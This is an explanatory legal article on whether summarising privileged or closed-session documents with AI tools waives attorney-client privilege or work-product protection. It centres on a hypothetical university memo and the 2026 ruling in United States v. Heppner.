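# Does Summarising Privileged or Closed-Session Material with AI Waive Its Protection?

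## Privilege, waiver and what happens when an AI tool summarises a document

In American law, attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications that a client and a lawyer exchange to get or give legal advice. Work product is a separate protection for material that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation, which the other side normally cannot demand. Open-meetings statutes also let public bodies such as councils, school boards and state universities hold part of a meeting, the closed session, in private. Waiver is the loss of privilege or work-product protection through the holder's own conduct, usually by disclosing the material.

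Companies, universities, agencies and councils now use AI tools to read, transcribe and summarise documents and meetings that these rules cover. Most of these tools run on the provider's computers, so a document has to be sent to an outside company to be summarised. Whether this counts as disclosure to an outsider is a new question for the courts. *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt*, a June 2026 commentary in Security Boulevard, dates the first real split among federal courts to February of that year.

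Suppose a former contractor is suing a public university. The university's lawyer writes a 12-page memo of legal advice on what happened, how strong the claim is and how much it would be worth paying to settle. The governing board discusses the memo in closed session. Someone in the board office then gives the memo to an AI tool and asks for a one-page summary.

### What each protection covers

To be privileged, a communication must pass between a client and the client's lawyer, the client must intend it to be confidential and must in fact have kept it so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), a survey of the early AI cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes this test from a New York federal ruling of February 2026. The university's memo meets all three conditions on the day the lawyer sends it. The board's discussion probably does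 too, if the lawyer is in the room to advise.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the reasoning behind the rule in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers can give sound advice only if clients tell them everything, and clients will hold back if an opponent might later read what they said. The Court also said that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. If the memo records that the university paid the contractor four months late, the contractor cannot demand the memo, but can still question the finance officer under oath about when the university paid.

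Paragraph (b)(3) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, governs work product in federal civil cases. It covers documents and tangible things that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The rule lists consultants, insurers and agents as representatives alongside attorneys, so a document can qualify even if no lawyer worked on it. An opponent can still obtain the material by showing that it is relevant, that the opponent has substantial need of it, and that no substantial equivalent is available without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect against disclosure of mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories, which lawyers call opinion work product. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say that opinion work product is always protected,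 but held that ordinary need and hardship would not be enough to compel disclosure of a lawyer's notes of witness interviews, since such notes tend to reveal what the lawyer thought important.

Most federal appeals courts protect a document if someone prepared it "because of" the prospect of litigation. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied that test in *United States v. Deloitte* and held that a document can also serve a business purpose without losing protection. The Fifth Circuit is stricter and requires litigation to be the primary motivating purpose. A university's memo on the contractor's lawsuit passes either test, but a routine briefing on contract management that mentions the lawsuit in one paragraph might fail both, or be protected only in that paragraph.

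### How each protection is lost

*Deloitte* also shows how the two waiver tests differ. Privilege protects a confidential relationship, so a client who voluntarily shows the lawyer's advice to an outsider acts inconsistently with that relationship and waives the privilege. (Courts make an exception for some helpers whom the lawyer needs in order to advise, such as an accountant who explains the client's books.) Work product protection lets each side prepare its case without the other looking on, so showing the material to a third party waives protection only if the third party is an adversary or a conduit to one.

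Dow, the chemical company, had given its auditor, Deloitte, documents about the tax treatment of a partnership, and the government sought them for a tax dispute. The government conceded that the documents were work product but argued that Dow had waived the protection because auditors and clients sometimes end up in disputes, which made Deloitte a potential adversary. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because, if a possible future dispute were enough, every voluntary disclosure would waive the protection. The test is whether the recipient could be an adversary in the sort of litigation the documents address, and Dow had expected a dispute with the tax authorities, not with its auditor. The court contrasted a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost the protection by giving expense reports to the audit arm of the Defense Department, its most likely opponent in any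 dispute over expenses.

An AI provider is in roughly the same position as Deloitte, since it is not the contractor suing the university and has no stake in the lawsuit. The remaining question is whether the provider is a conduit to the contractor. To decide that issue for Deloitte, the court asked whether the disclosing party had a reasonable basis for expecting confidentiality. A promise can supply one if it is "relatively strong and sufficiently unqualified". In earlier cases, an assurance to keep material confidential "to the extent possible" had not been enough, and neither had a promise only to give notice before releasing documents. The auditors' professional code was enough, although it contained an exception for valid subpoenas. The court reasoned that a claim of work-product protection is itself a challenge to the subpoena, so Deloitte could refuse to hand over the documents and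 Dow could step in to defend them, as they did.

That reasoning transfers fairly well to software contracts. A customer should not lose work-product protection because its provider reserves only the right to answer a subpoena, at least if the provider resists or gives warning first. Terms that let the provider pass inputs to others for its own purposes look much more like the promise that failed to preserve protection. But *Deloitte* settles nothing about privilege, for which the older, stricter rule on disclosure to outsiders still applies. Even on work product, the district courts had disagreed about disclosure to auditors. The opinion lists nine rulings that found no waiver and two that did.

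How much protection is lost also varies. Courts sometimes find subject-matter waiver, which extends to undisclosed material on the same subject. A party that discloses documents by mistake may be able to use clawback, the procedure for getting them back and barring their use.

### Who can waive for an institution

The memo belongs to the university, which can act only through people. Two Supreme Court decisions about companies bear on this problem, but they support different conclusions.

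In *Upjohn*, the company's lawyers were investigating payments to foreign officials. They sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed the recipients and some 33 other officers and employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had ruled that the privilege covers only the "control group", the senior people who can act on legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit because middle-level and lower-level employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. It held that the communications were privileged because the employees had spoken to counsel at their superiors' direction, about their own duties, knowing that the purpose was legal advice, and the company had kept the answers confidential.

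The power to waive the privilege is much narrower. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the trustee of a bankrupt Chicago commodity broker had waived the company's privilege so that its former lawyer would have to answer 23 questions from a regulator. A former director objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trustee. The Court said that a corporation must waive its privilege through individuals with the power to act for it. In a solvent company, that power lies with management, normally the officers and directors, and passes to new managers when control changes. Neither side disputed this rule for solvent companies, so the Court did not have to defend it.

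Together, the rulings mean that dozens of people may properly hold privileged material but only a handful can waive the privilege. Suppose an assistant in the board office pastes the memo into a consumer AI tool, one that runs on standard public terms, against the university's written policy. The university will argue that an assistant cannot waive the institution's privilege, any more than she could settle the lawsuit. The contractor will answer that privilege depends on the client actually keeping the communication confidential, and that the university did not. Both arguments are respectable, and *Weintraub* does not resolve the dispute, because that case concerned which managers controlled the privilege and involved no leak. A court would probably look at what the university did to prevent the upload. An office that banned such tools and supplied a safer one is in a stronger position than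 one that let staff do as they liked, and an office that encouraged the practice can hardly call it unauthorised.

By analogy with a company, the power to waive a public university's privilege presumably belongs to the governing board or the officers to whom it delegates, not to a single trustee.

### Two other kinds of secrecy

Lawyers also owe clients an ethical duty of confidentiality, which is wider than the privilege. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an older American Bar Association code on the lawyer's obligation to hold a client's "confidences and secrets" inviolate. Privilege applies when someone tries to compel evidence, but the ethical duty binds the lawyer all the time and covers things learned from a witness or a stranger's file, which no privilege would cover. A lawyer who puts the memo into a tool with poor confidentiality safeguards may therefore face professional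 discipline even if a judge later finds the privilege intact. The assistant in the board office is not a lawyer and owes no such duty, but her upload may do the university's case more harm.

Closed-session secrecy comes from statute and can apply with no lawyer present. Open-meetings laws differ from state to state, but a board can typically close a session to discuss matters such as personnel or lawsuits. Both privilege and closed-session law may therefore protect the board's discussion of the memo, and a court that finds that one no longer applies must still decide whether the other does.

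### Following the memo through the software

An AI tool returns a summary within seconds, so users can easily miss how many places the memo has been. The table lists those places for a typical tool that runs on the provider's servers.

| Step | What happens to the memo | Who outside the university could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A person uploads it, or an assistant with access to office mail and files finds it | No one new at this point |
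| Prompt | The software joins the memo's text to the instruction to summarise it | No one new |
| Processing | The provider's servers run the model on the text | Normally no person; machines handle it |
| Logs | The provider may store the prompt and the answer | Provider staff with access, anyone with a valid court order, a thief |
| Review and training | Staff may read some chats, and the provider may train models on them | Human reviewers; possibly later users, if a model repeats the text |
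| Output | The summary appears in the user's history or mailbox | The same people who could see the logs |
| Onward sharing | Someone forwards the summary or makes a link to it | Whoever receives it or finds the link |

In *Position*, a paper on privacy in language models, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) distinguish what users type into a system from what the system retrieves from documents and connected services. Someone who pastes a lawyer's memo into a chatbot has chosen to send it, but someone who asks an AI office assistant "what is going on with the contractor?" may not know that the software will pull the memo from a mailbox to answer. Waiver normally requires a voluntary act, and in the second case it is hard to say who performed one.

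Many retrieval systems make documents searchable by converting them into vectors, long lists of numbers that encode the meaning of fragments of text. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, a 2026 article, the barrister Fields rejects the argument that this makes AI tools safe because nobody can read a vector and so the provider has received nothing. Researchers at Cornell have reconstructed text from its vectors without the original document. Their method recovered names, dates and financial details from corporate emails and medical records. An independent model detected leaked information in the reconstructions of most documents, and in some tests of over 80 per cent.

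Fields is right that the argument fails, but a simpler reason is that many providers also keep the conversation itself in plain text, whatever the model does with numbers. Mireshghallah and Li collected the consumer terms in force in autumn 2025. Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google's default for its Gemini assistant was 18 months. If a user pressed thumbs up under an answer, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to ten years, whatever the user's other settings. It could also keep prompts flagged by its safety filters for up to two years. Providers revise such terms often, so the figures date quickly, but an assistant who summarises the memo and clicks thumbs up may be leaving a readable copy with the provider for up to a decade.

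Deleting a chat does not always remove the record. Google did not delete conversations that human reviewers had already looked at. In May 2025, in litigation between the New York Times and OpenAI, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including those deleted by users who were not parties to the case. Other people's lawyers do look for such records. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the Washington Post had found chat histories in use in 12 legal cases.

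An enterprise AI tool is one that an institution uses under a business contract limiting retention, training and disclosure. Fields points out that even Microsoft's Copilot processes documents on cloud servers outside the customer's own systems, and that the contract distinguishes it from a public chatbot. Some enterprise customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts. Mireshghallah and Li note that the 2025 preservation order did not affect those customers.

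Fields suggests that before uploading anything confidential, lawyers should find out whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see it. This is excellent advice for a busy lawyer, but as a statement of American law it is too strict for work product, because Dow's documents kept their protection after Deloitte's auditors saw them. A human reviewer who is bound to secrecy and has no link to the contractor looks much like those auditors. The rule is probably closer to the law on privilege, which can be lost merely because an outsider is present. It may even be too generous there, if a court treats the provider as an outsider whether or not a human reads the text.

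### The precedent of email and cloud storage

Similar doubts about privilege arose when lawyers began to use email. Some ethics opinions warned that ordinary messages, which pass through other companies' systems, might be too insecure for privileged advice. According to Security Boulevard, courts eventually settled on the rule that privilege survived electronic transmission if lawyers took reasonable precautions. Cloud storage raised the same worry, because privileged files now sat on servers belonging to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Again the question was whether counsel had used reasonable care, imposed duties of confidentiality and kept control of the information. Online legal research caused less concern, although a lawyer's searches on Westlaw or Lexis can reveal the theory of a case.

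The commentary sketches this history broadly and cites no rulings, but the lesson is fair. Hardly any privilege would be left if passing through an outside company's computers were enough to destroy it. The analogy is strong for an enterprise tool whose provider does little more than process the memo and return the result. It is weaker for a consumer tool whose provider may keep the memo, let staff read it and use it to improve a product, since an ordinary document-storage contract gives the host much less freedom. Fields also argues that any cloud system can be hacked and that the law has never treated vulnerability to theft as waiver. The provider's own use of the material is different because the user agreed to it.

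### Three questions about one summary

People who ask whether an AI summary "waives privilege" are usually asking several questions at once. The one-page summary of the university's memo, mentioned earlier, is an example.

The first question is whether giving the 12 source pages to the tool disclosed them. The answer depends on the tool's terms, on who uploaded the pages and with what authority, and on which protection the university claims. The memo could lose its privilege but keep its work-product protection.

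A summary that restates the lawyer's advice reveals that advice, so a court has good reason to treat it as it treats the memo, provided that nobody has already waived the protection. The summary may be protected even though the lawyer did not write it. One of the documents in *Deloitte* was an auditor's record of a meeting at which Dow's lawyers had discussed possible litigation. The government argued that a document Deloitte had written could not be Dow's work product. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, focusing on what information the record contained, and sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the document in private and separate the lawyers' analysis from anything else. An AI summary of a closed session might need the same treatment, with the part about the lawsuit withheld and, if the open-meetings law allows it, the discussion of parking fees released.

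A summary is harder to classify when no lawyer wrote it. A lawyer's interview notes get special protection because the lawyer chose what to record. If software condenses 40 witness statements with no instruction beyond "summarise these", no lawyer chose what to include, so the claim to opinion work product is weak. Ordinary work-product protection may still apply if the university made the summary for the lawsuit.

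Finally, someone may share the summary later. The AI tool hardly matters here. If a trustee forwards the summary to a friend at the local newspaper, the university has a leak, just as it would if the trustee had typed the summary himself. Software does make accidents easier. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, that were exposed through public links. A one-page summary is also easier to pass around than a 12-page memo, and it may lack the lawyer's "privileged and confidential" heading, so the next recipient may not know there is anything to protect.

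## United States v. Heppner: a client puts legal matters into a consumer chatbot

*United States v. Heppner* is one of the February 2026 rulings that began the disagreement among federal courts. Its facts are simpler than the university's because the client was one man using a chatbot himself. Bradley Heppner was the chairman of GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after a grand jury had subpoenaed him and he knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work on his defence. He already had lawyers from Quinn Emanuel, the firm that later published the survey of early AI cases.

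FBI agents arrested Heppner in early November 2025, searched his home, and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers then told the government that the material included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, in which he had outlined a defence strategy and what he might argue on the facts and the law. The lawyers claimed privilege because he had typed in things he learned from them, made the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. The prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside unread until a judge ruled.

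Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench on 10 February 2026. He also suggested that the documents could cause problems if the government used them at trial, according to *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (Law360, 2026). A week later he gave his reasons in a 12-page opinion, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). As far as he knew, no American court had decided whether privilege or work-product protection covers what a person under criminal investigation types into a publicly available AI tool.

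### Why the chats were not privileged

Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two, and perhaps all three, of the elements of privilege: a lawyer in the exchange, confidentiality and the purpose of legal advice.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner did not argue that it was. The judge quoted a 2025 ruling from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which said that a legal discussion between two non-lawyers is not privileged without an attorney-client relationship. In his view that was enough to defeat the claim. He also answered commentators who compare typing into a chatbot to using an online word processor. Using a word processor does not make anything privileged, he wrote, and every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. He took that phrase from an article by the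 law professor Ira Robbins, who argues against creating a privilege for AI.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), Curl, a Harvard law student, and Kshirsagar, who runs Princeton's technology policy clinic, criticise much of the opinion but accept this part. They say that if Heppner had typed "securities fraud defense strategies" into Google and later given his lawyer the printout, the search results would not be privileged, and neither would a conversation with a knowledgeable friend who was not a lawyer.

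They add that the result would probably be the same if Heppner had written his thoughts on a legal pad and the FBI had taken it from his desk before he gave it to his lawyer. Rakoff seems to disagree. He wrote that the documents were not like confidential notes that a client prepares to share with a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. That implies that private notes for a lawyer can be privileged even though no lawyer is present when the client writes them. If so, the absence of a lawyer from the chat does not quite settle the matter. Heppner could argue that he was using the chatbot to write notes for his lawyers, and the best answer is that he shared those notes with a third party. The outcome therefore depends more on the confidentiality ruling than the judge's own account suggests.

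The judge held that the chats were not confidential, both because a third party ran the tool and because of Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the February 2025 version he cited, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them to train Claude, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". It could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena. He concluded that a user who had agreed to those terms could not reasonably expect confidentiality.

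Rakoff was less sure about the purpose of the communications, calling the issue perhaps "a closer call". Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. Rakoff replied that, since Heppner had acted on his own initiative, the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice, and it recommended consulting a lawyer.

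This is the weakest part of the opinion. Chatbots routinely attach such disclaimers to answers that closely resemble legal advice, and a man who asks for help with his defence strategy presumably wants legal advice. More importantly, a client cannot win under the judge's framing. Even if Heppner had sincerely wanted legal advice from Claude, he would have lost because Claude is not a lawyer. The purpose element makes more sense as a test of whether the client was preparing to consult his actual lawyer, and on that reading the defence had a respectable argument.

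The judge was more convincing on whether Heppner gained privilege by later sharing the contents with his lawyers. A document that is not privileged does not become so when a client passes it to counsel. Otherwise, clients could protect any document by sending it to a law firm.

### Why they were not work product

In civil cases, Rule 26 protects documents that a party prepares for litigation, with or without a lawyer. Heppner's case was criminal, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has described work product in such cases as material "prepared by or at the behest of counsel". Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had made the documents in anticipation of litigation, but they still failed this test. Heppner's lawyers had told Rakoff that their client acted "on his own volition", so he was not their agent. They had also conceded that the documents affected their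 strategy afterwards but did not reflect it when Heppner created them.

The defence cited a federal rule of criminal procedure that exempts a defendant's own reports and memoranda from pretrial discovery. The judge found the rule irrelevant because the FBI had taken the documents under a search warrant that the defence did not challenge, and the government had never asked for them in discovery. The defence also cited *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil ruling from the same court. In that case, a magistrate judge let a plaintiff withhold communications with a lawyer who later became her husband, though there was no proof that he was acting as her counsel at the time or that any other lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih* because, in his view, the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space to prepare.

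The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), found the loss of work-product protection surprising because that protection is usually harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) give the fullest defence of the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, published in June by the federal court bar association for the Northern District of New York. Langan is a career law clerk to a judge in that district, and the other two were summer interns in the same chambers. The three point out that the phrase "by or at the behest of counsel" comes from a Second Circuit decision more than 20 years old, and that a trial judge has to follow the appeals court even if he expects it to change its position.

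That is a good defence of the result in a criminal case, but not of the disagreement with *Shih*. Rakoff could have said that *Shih* was a civil case under Rule 26, which expressly covers documents prepared by a party, and that Heppner's case was criminal. By rejecting *Shih*'s reasoning instead, he gave civil litigants in New York an argument to quote against their opponents that the text of Rule 26 does not support. The contractor suing the university would get little help from this part of the opinion. Federal judges in Michigan and Colorado have already protected AI-assisted material that self-represented litigants prepared for civil suits.

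### The footnote on waiver

Many summaries of the case reduce all this to the claim that Heppner waived privilege by using AI. Shaw's *United States v. Heppner* (2026) reports a holding that a defendant's use of generative AI can waive both privilege and work-product protection. Langan and colleagues, who think the judge was right, also describe the ruling as one about waiver. The law firm Venable warned in February, in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), that claims of automatic waiver overstated the ruling.

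Under the main holdings, Heppner's chats were never protected, so he had nothing to waive. The work-product ruling does not involve waiver.

Rakoff addressed waiver only in a footnote. At the hearing, Heppner's lawyers had suggested "in passing" that the documents might be privileged because they incorporated information the lawyers had given him. Rakoff answered that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other outsider. He added that, given the privacy policy, Heppner could not reasonably expect that nobody else would see it.

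The judge did not find that any particular input was privileged. *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the case as one about prompts "that contain privileged information", but that was only the defence's suggestion. The suggestion fits awkwardly with the defence's concession that the documents did not reflect counsel's strategy, though Heppner may have typed in facts his lawyers had told him, or the charges they expected, without revealing what they planned to do. The opinion does not show whether he did.

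The short footnote matters more than the rest of the opinion to anyone who wants to summarise a lawyer's memo. Heppner was mostly making new documents, and the main holdings explain why new documents made with a chatbot do not start out privileged. But the university's memo was privileged from the day the lawyer sent it, so if somebody in the board office pastes it into a consumer tool, the contractor will quote the footnote to argue that the privilege was waived.

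The university would have several answers. Heppner held his own privilege and could give it up by himself, whereas an assistant in the board office has no obvious power to give up the university's. The footnote was not necessary to the result, since the documents would have been unprotected without it, so even a judge inclined to defer to the opinion could treat it as a side remark. The footnote also covers only what Heppner typed in. The prosecutors had not asked for his letters from his lawyers or an account of their meetings, and the judge did not say whether those had lost protection too, so the question of subject-matter waiver remains open.

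The footnote is also broader than the main text. On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on both the privacy policy and the third party's involvement, so a tool with better terms might still keep material confidential. In the footnote, sharing with Claude and Anthropic is enough for waiver, and the policy is a further reason. Read literally, that would cover an enterprise AI tool whose provider promises never to look at the data, and perhaps cloud storage as well. The judge probably did not mean to decide so much in answer to an argument he thought counsel had barely made.

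### Kovel and counsel-directed use

*United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 Second Circuit decision, is the main source of the exception for helpers whom a lawyer needs. Kovel, an accountant at a firm of tax lawyers, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about what a client under investigation had told him. The trial judge held him in contempt, but the Second Circuit set that ruling aside. The court compared an accountant to an interpreter, because complicated accounts may be as foreign to a lawyer as a language the lawyer does not speak. The helper's involvement does not destroy the privilege, provided that the client speaks in confidence and wants legal advice from the lawyer, not merely accounting help.

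The court also made the privilege depend on who brings in the helper. The privilege covers what a client tells an accountant whom the lawyer has engaged to help make sense of the client's story, but not what the client told his own accountant before consulting a lawyer. The judges knew the distinction would sometimes look arbitrary, but they saw no other way to help lawyers who need accountants without creating a general privilege for accountants.

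That distinction counted against Heppner, because he used Claude on his own initiative and then gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff wrote that if they had directed him to use it, Claude might arguably have worked in a manner "akin to a highly trained professional" who acts as the lawyer's agent within the privilege. The judge qualified this statement heavily and did not have to decide the point.

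Lawyers have nevertheless based advice on it. Bloomberg Law, in *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), suggests that businesses set up their legal chatbots as agents of counsel and have counsel oversee any use of AI in legal matters. It also warns that the judge's reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. That seems right. An employee who asks a company chatbot whether a contract is enforceable, without a lawyer's involvement, is not talking to a lawyer either, even if the company has a good contract with the provider.

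A lawyer's instruction would not remove *Kovel*'s confidentiality requirement or change the provider's terms. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use the same free chatbot under the same policy, they could have answered the judge on agency and purpose, but not obviously on confidentiality. Rakoff made the remark about agency in the part of the opinion that discusses purpose, and he did not explain how it would fit with the confidentiality requirement.

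A lawyer's general approval may not count as direction either. Alongside *Kovel*, Rakoff cited *United States v. Adlman* (1995), in which the Second Circuit refused to apply the exception to an accounting firm's memo because the company could not show that the firm had written it while working for the company's lawyer rather than as part of its usual services. A university that wants to rely on *Kovel* should therefore have its lawyer specify in writing beforehand which tool the board office is to use, for which documents, and how the result will help the lawyer give advice. A clause in the staff handbook that allows AI "for legal and other purposes" looks more like the arrangement that failed in *Adlman*.

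Curl and Kshirsagar think the *Kovel* remark exposes a contradiction, because the judge treats Claude as software when he denies that it can have a trusting relationship with anyone, but as something like a human professional when he imagines it as an agent. The two passages can be reconciled, because the trust that matters in *Kovel* is between the client and the lawyer, and the helper only enables them to communicate. A helper such as an interpreter need not be the client's confidant, and possibly need not be a person.

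### Do the provider's terms settle confidentiality?

Curl and Kshirsagar wish the judge had stopped once he found that Heppner was not communicating with his lawyer. They object that he made a defendant's ability to prepare in confidence depend on a company's terms of service, which few users read and none negotiate. They say Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many cloud services for lawyers have similar terms, so the same reasoning could apply to any draft a client writes in an online document or sends by webmail. Courts have usually accepted cloud storage of privileged files, and the American Bar Association's ethics opinions let lawyers send client information over the internet if they take reasonable steps to protect it.

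The comparison with webmail is a serious problem for the opinion. Langan and colleagues, who defend the opinion, concede that AI providers' terms on data access and disclosure to governments resemble those of ordinary cloud companies, which courts have not treated as destroying confidentiality.

Still, the terms in *Heppner* went further than the exception for valid subpoenas that the court tolerated in *Deloitte*, because Anthropic had reserved the right to disclose data in connection with disputes without any subpoena. Some webmail providers may have reserved the same right. If so, the law has tolerated it for email for reasons that have little to do with the wording of the terms. Email carries a message from one person to another, and everyone understands that the provider is only a carrier, whereas a consumer chatbot has no second person at the other end and the company may keep the message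 to improve its product.

Curl and Kshirsagar also cite two rulings in which courts relied on users' reasonable expectations despite written policies. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee who used a work computer to reach her personal email did not lose privilege merely because her employer had a policy of monitoring internet traffic. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails "as against the government".

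The 2024 ruling comes from the court that would hear Heppner's appeal, but it concerns the expectation of privacy against the government, which determines whether investigators need a warrant. The FBI had one when it searched Heppner's home. Privilege requires that the client keep the communication from outsiders generally. For example, the police need a warrant to open a letter to a friend, but the letter is not privileged. The New Jersey ruling is more relevant because that dispute was about privilege. It supports treating a policy as evidence of what a user could expect, but not as decisive on its own.

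A more ambitious objection comes from Bridget Mary McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association and a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes AI software for courts. Langan and colleagues describe this objection and reply to it. McCormack and Klapper say the judge mistook a machine for a participant in a conversation. They argue that the law treats disclosure to a third party as waiver because the third party might testify, have to produce the information, or choose to reveal it. In their view, Claude can do none of these things, so typing into it is no more a disclosure than typing into a word processor.

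Langan and colleagues reply that the model might, in theory, reproduce a sufficiently distinctive sentence from Heppner's prompts in an answer to a stranger. Anthropic's policy of January 2026 allows it to train on users' inputs unless they opt out, and researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce text from their training data. In 2021 one team extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A study from January 2026 reported extracting large portions of copyrighted books from four commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

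They accept that the risk may be small enough to count as reasonable, and it probably is. Famous books appear many times in training data, so a model's ability to recite them is weak evidence that it could recite a conversation that appears once, if at all. The judge also did not say whether Heppner had opted out of training. Langan and colleagues infer that he used the free version and note that Anthropic does not train on inputs to its commercial products by default.

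A simpler reply to McCormack and Klapper is that the third party was Anthropic. The footnote names both Claude and Anthropic, and Anthropic is a company with employees, lawyers and a policy that lets it pass data on. It can choose to reveal what a user typed, and a court can order it to do so. At least two of the dangers that McCormack and Klapper associate with disclosure to outsiders were therefore present. The judge did write loosely, as when he said that Heppner "communicated with" Claude, but his reasoning still holds if "Claude" is replaced with "Anthropic".

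Webmail remains a difficulty, because Google and Microsoft are companies too. It is probably most sensible to treat the terms of service as one piece of evidence about whether the client took reasonable care. Curl and Kshirsagar propose asking whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. They want the terms kept out of the analysis, but it is hard to judge a client's steps without looking at the tool they chose. Picking a service that does not train on inputs and deletes them quickly is a step towards confidentiality, while using whichever free chatbot comes up first is not. A judge can draw that distinction without casting doubt on the confidentiality of webmail.

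### What a court can get from the provider

Rakoff also supported his confidentiality holding by quoting an order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In that order, issued on 5 January 2026 in a dispute over giving ChatGPT logs to the companies suing OpenAI, another federal judge in Manhattan said that users have no substantial privacy interests in conversations that they "voluntarily disclosed" to the platform and that it keeps in the normal course of business. Rakoff did not cite the 2025 order that required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones.

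Together the two orders show that a court can reach whatever a provider keeps, even when the users are not parties to the case and believed they had deleted their chats. The observation about privacy applies only if the provider keeps the conversations. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention agreements, so their accounts would hold little to produce. A modest privacy interest in a log also does not mean that the log is unprivileged. A judge deciding whether to release a mass of chats in a copyright case weighs users' general interest in privacy against the need for evidence, but privilege, where it exists, is not open to that balancing.

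The mere possibility of a court order is also weaker evidence of waiver than it may seem. A law firm ordered to hand over its files can claim privilege, and the auditors in *Deloitte* could contest a subpoena in much the same way. The New York State Bar Association's *How To Avoid an AI Horror Story* reports that courts have so far refused to treat a hack or the execution of a warrant, neither of which is the privilege holder's own act, as a loss of privilege.

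The FBI found the documents at Heppner's home, so nobody had to ask Anthropic for anything. Even a perfect deletion policy at Anthropic would not have helped him, because he had saved the results himself.

### Clients who cannot pay for human help

Curl and Kshirsagar are most worried about clients with less money than Heppner. A client who does not speak English might use an AI translator to write to her lawyer, and another might have a chatbot organise her records before a meeting to avoid wasting an expensive hour. Curl and Kshirsagar put the hourly cost of a legal interpreter at $50 to $150, a paralegal at $100 to $200, and a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. Clients who hire such people through their lawyers keep the privilege under *Kovel*, but those who use a cheap AI tool instead may lose it.

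The translator is the best example against the opinion, because the client is writing to her lawyer and the finding that no lawyer took part would not apply. The software does what the interpreter does in *Kovel*. She could lose the privilege only under the confidentiality reasoning, because of a clause in a privacy policy. To protect her, a court would have to say that using a translator is a reasonable way to talk to one's lawyer, whatever the terms. It could do so without disturbing the result in *Heppner*.

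Work-product protection covers only preparation for litigation, so someone who wants to understand a lease or sort out a tax question can rely only on privilege. A lawyer could often help just by telling the client which tool to use and why. But many clients will not think to ask, and the American Bar Association's opinions on technology are about lawyers' own use of it. Curl and Kshirsagar therefore want bar associations to explain when lawyers can direct clients to AI tools without forfeiting privilege, and to require lawyers to advise clients about these tools.

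### Zhuo, the verdict and a possible appeal

*United States v. Zhuo*, from the Northern District of New York, is the clearest sign that *Heppner* might spread to other criminal cases, but it is weak evidence. It appears in Charlotin's public database of rulings on whether litigants can obtain each other's AI prompts and outputs, dated 2 April 2026. According to the entry, a lawyer used the AI and the court "suggested" that privilege did not cover the associated legal advice. If that is accurate, the judge went further than Rakoff, who ruled only on a client's unsupervised use and thought that a lawyer's involvement might have helped. But the entry reports only a suggestion, not a holding, and the database wrongly describes Heppner as self-represented. Langan and colleagues, writing from the same district 11 weeks later, counted three federal rulings on whether AI use waives protection, and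 *Zhuo* was not among them.

A jury found Heppner guilty on all counts on 7 May, Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair Found Guilty of Looting $150 Million* (2026). He was due to be sentenced on 21 October, according to Kelly (2026), in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. The week before, Rakoff let him replace the Quinn Emanuel team after what court records called a "complete breakdown in communications". The court then postponed the sentencing without setting a new date. Kelly says that Heppner reportedly plans to appeal.

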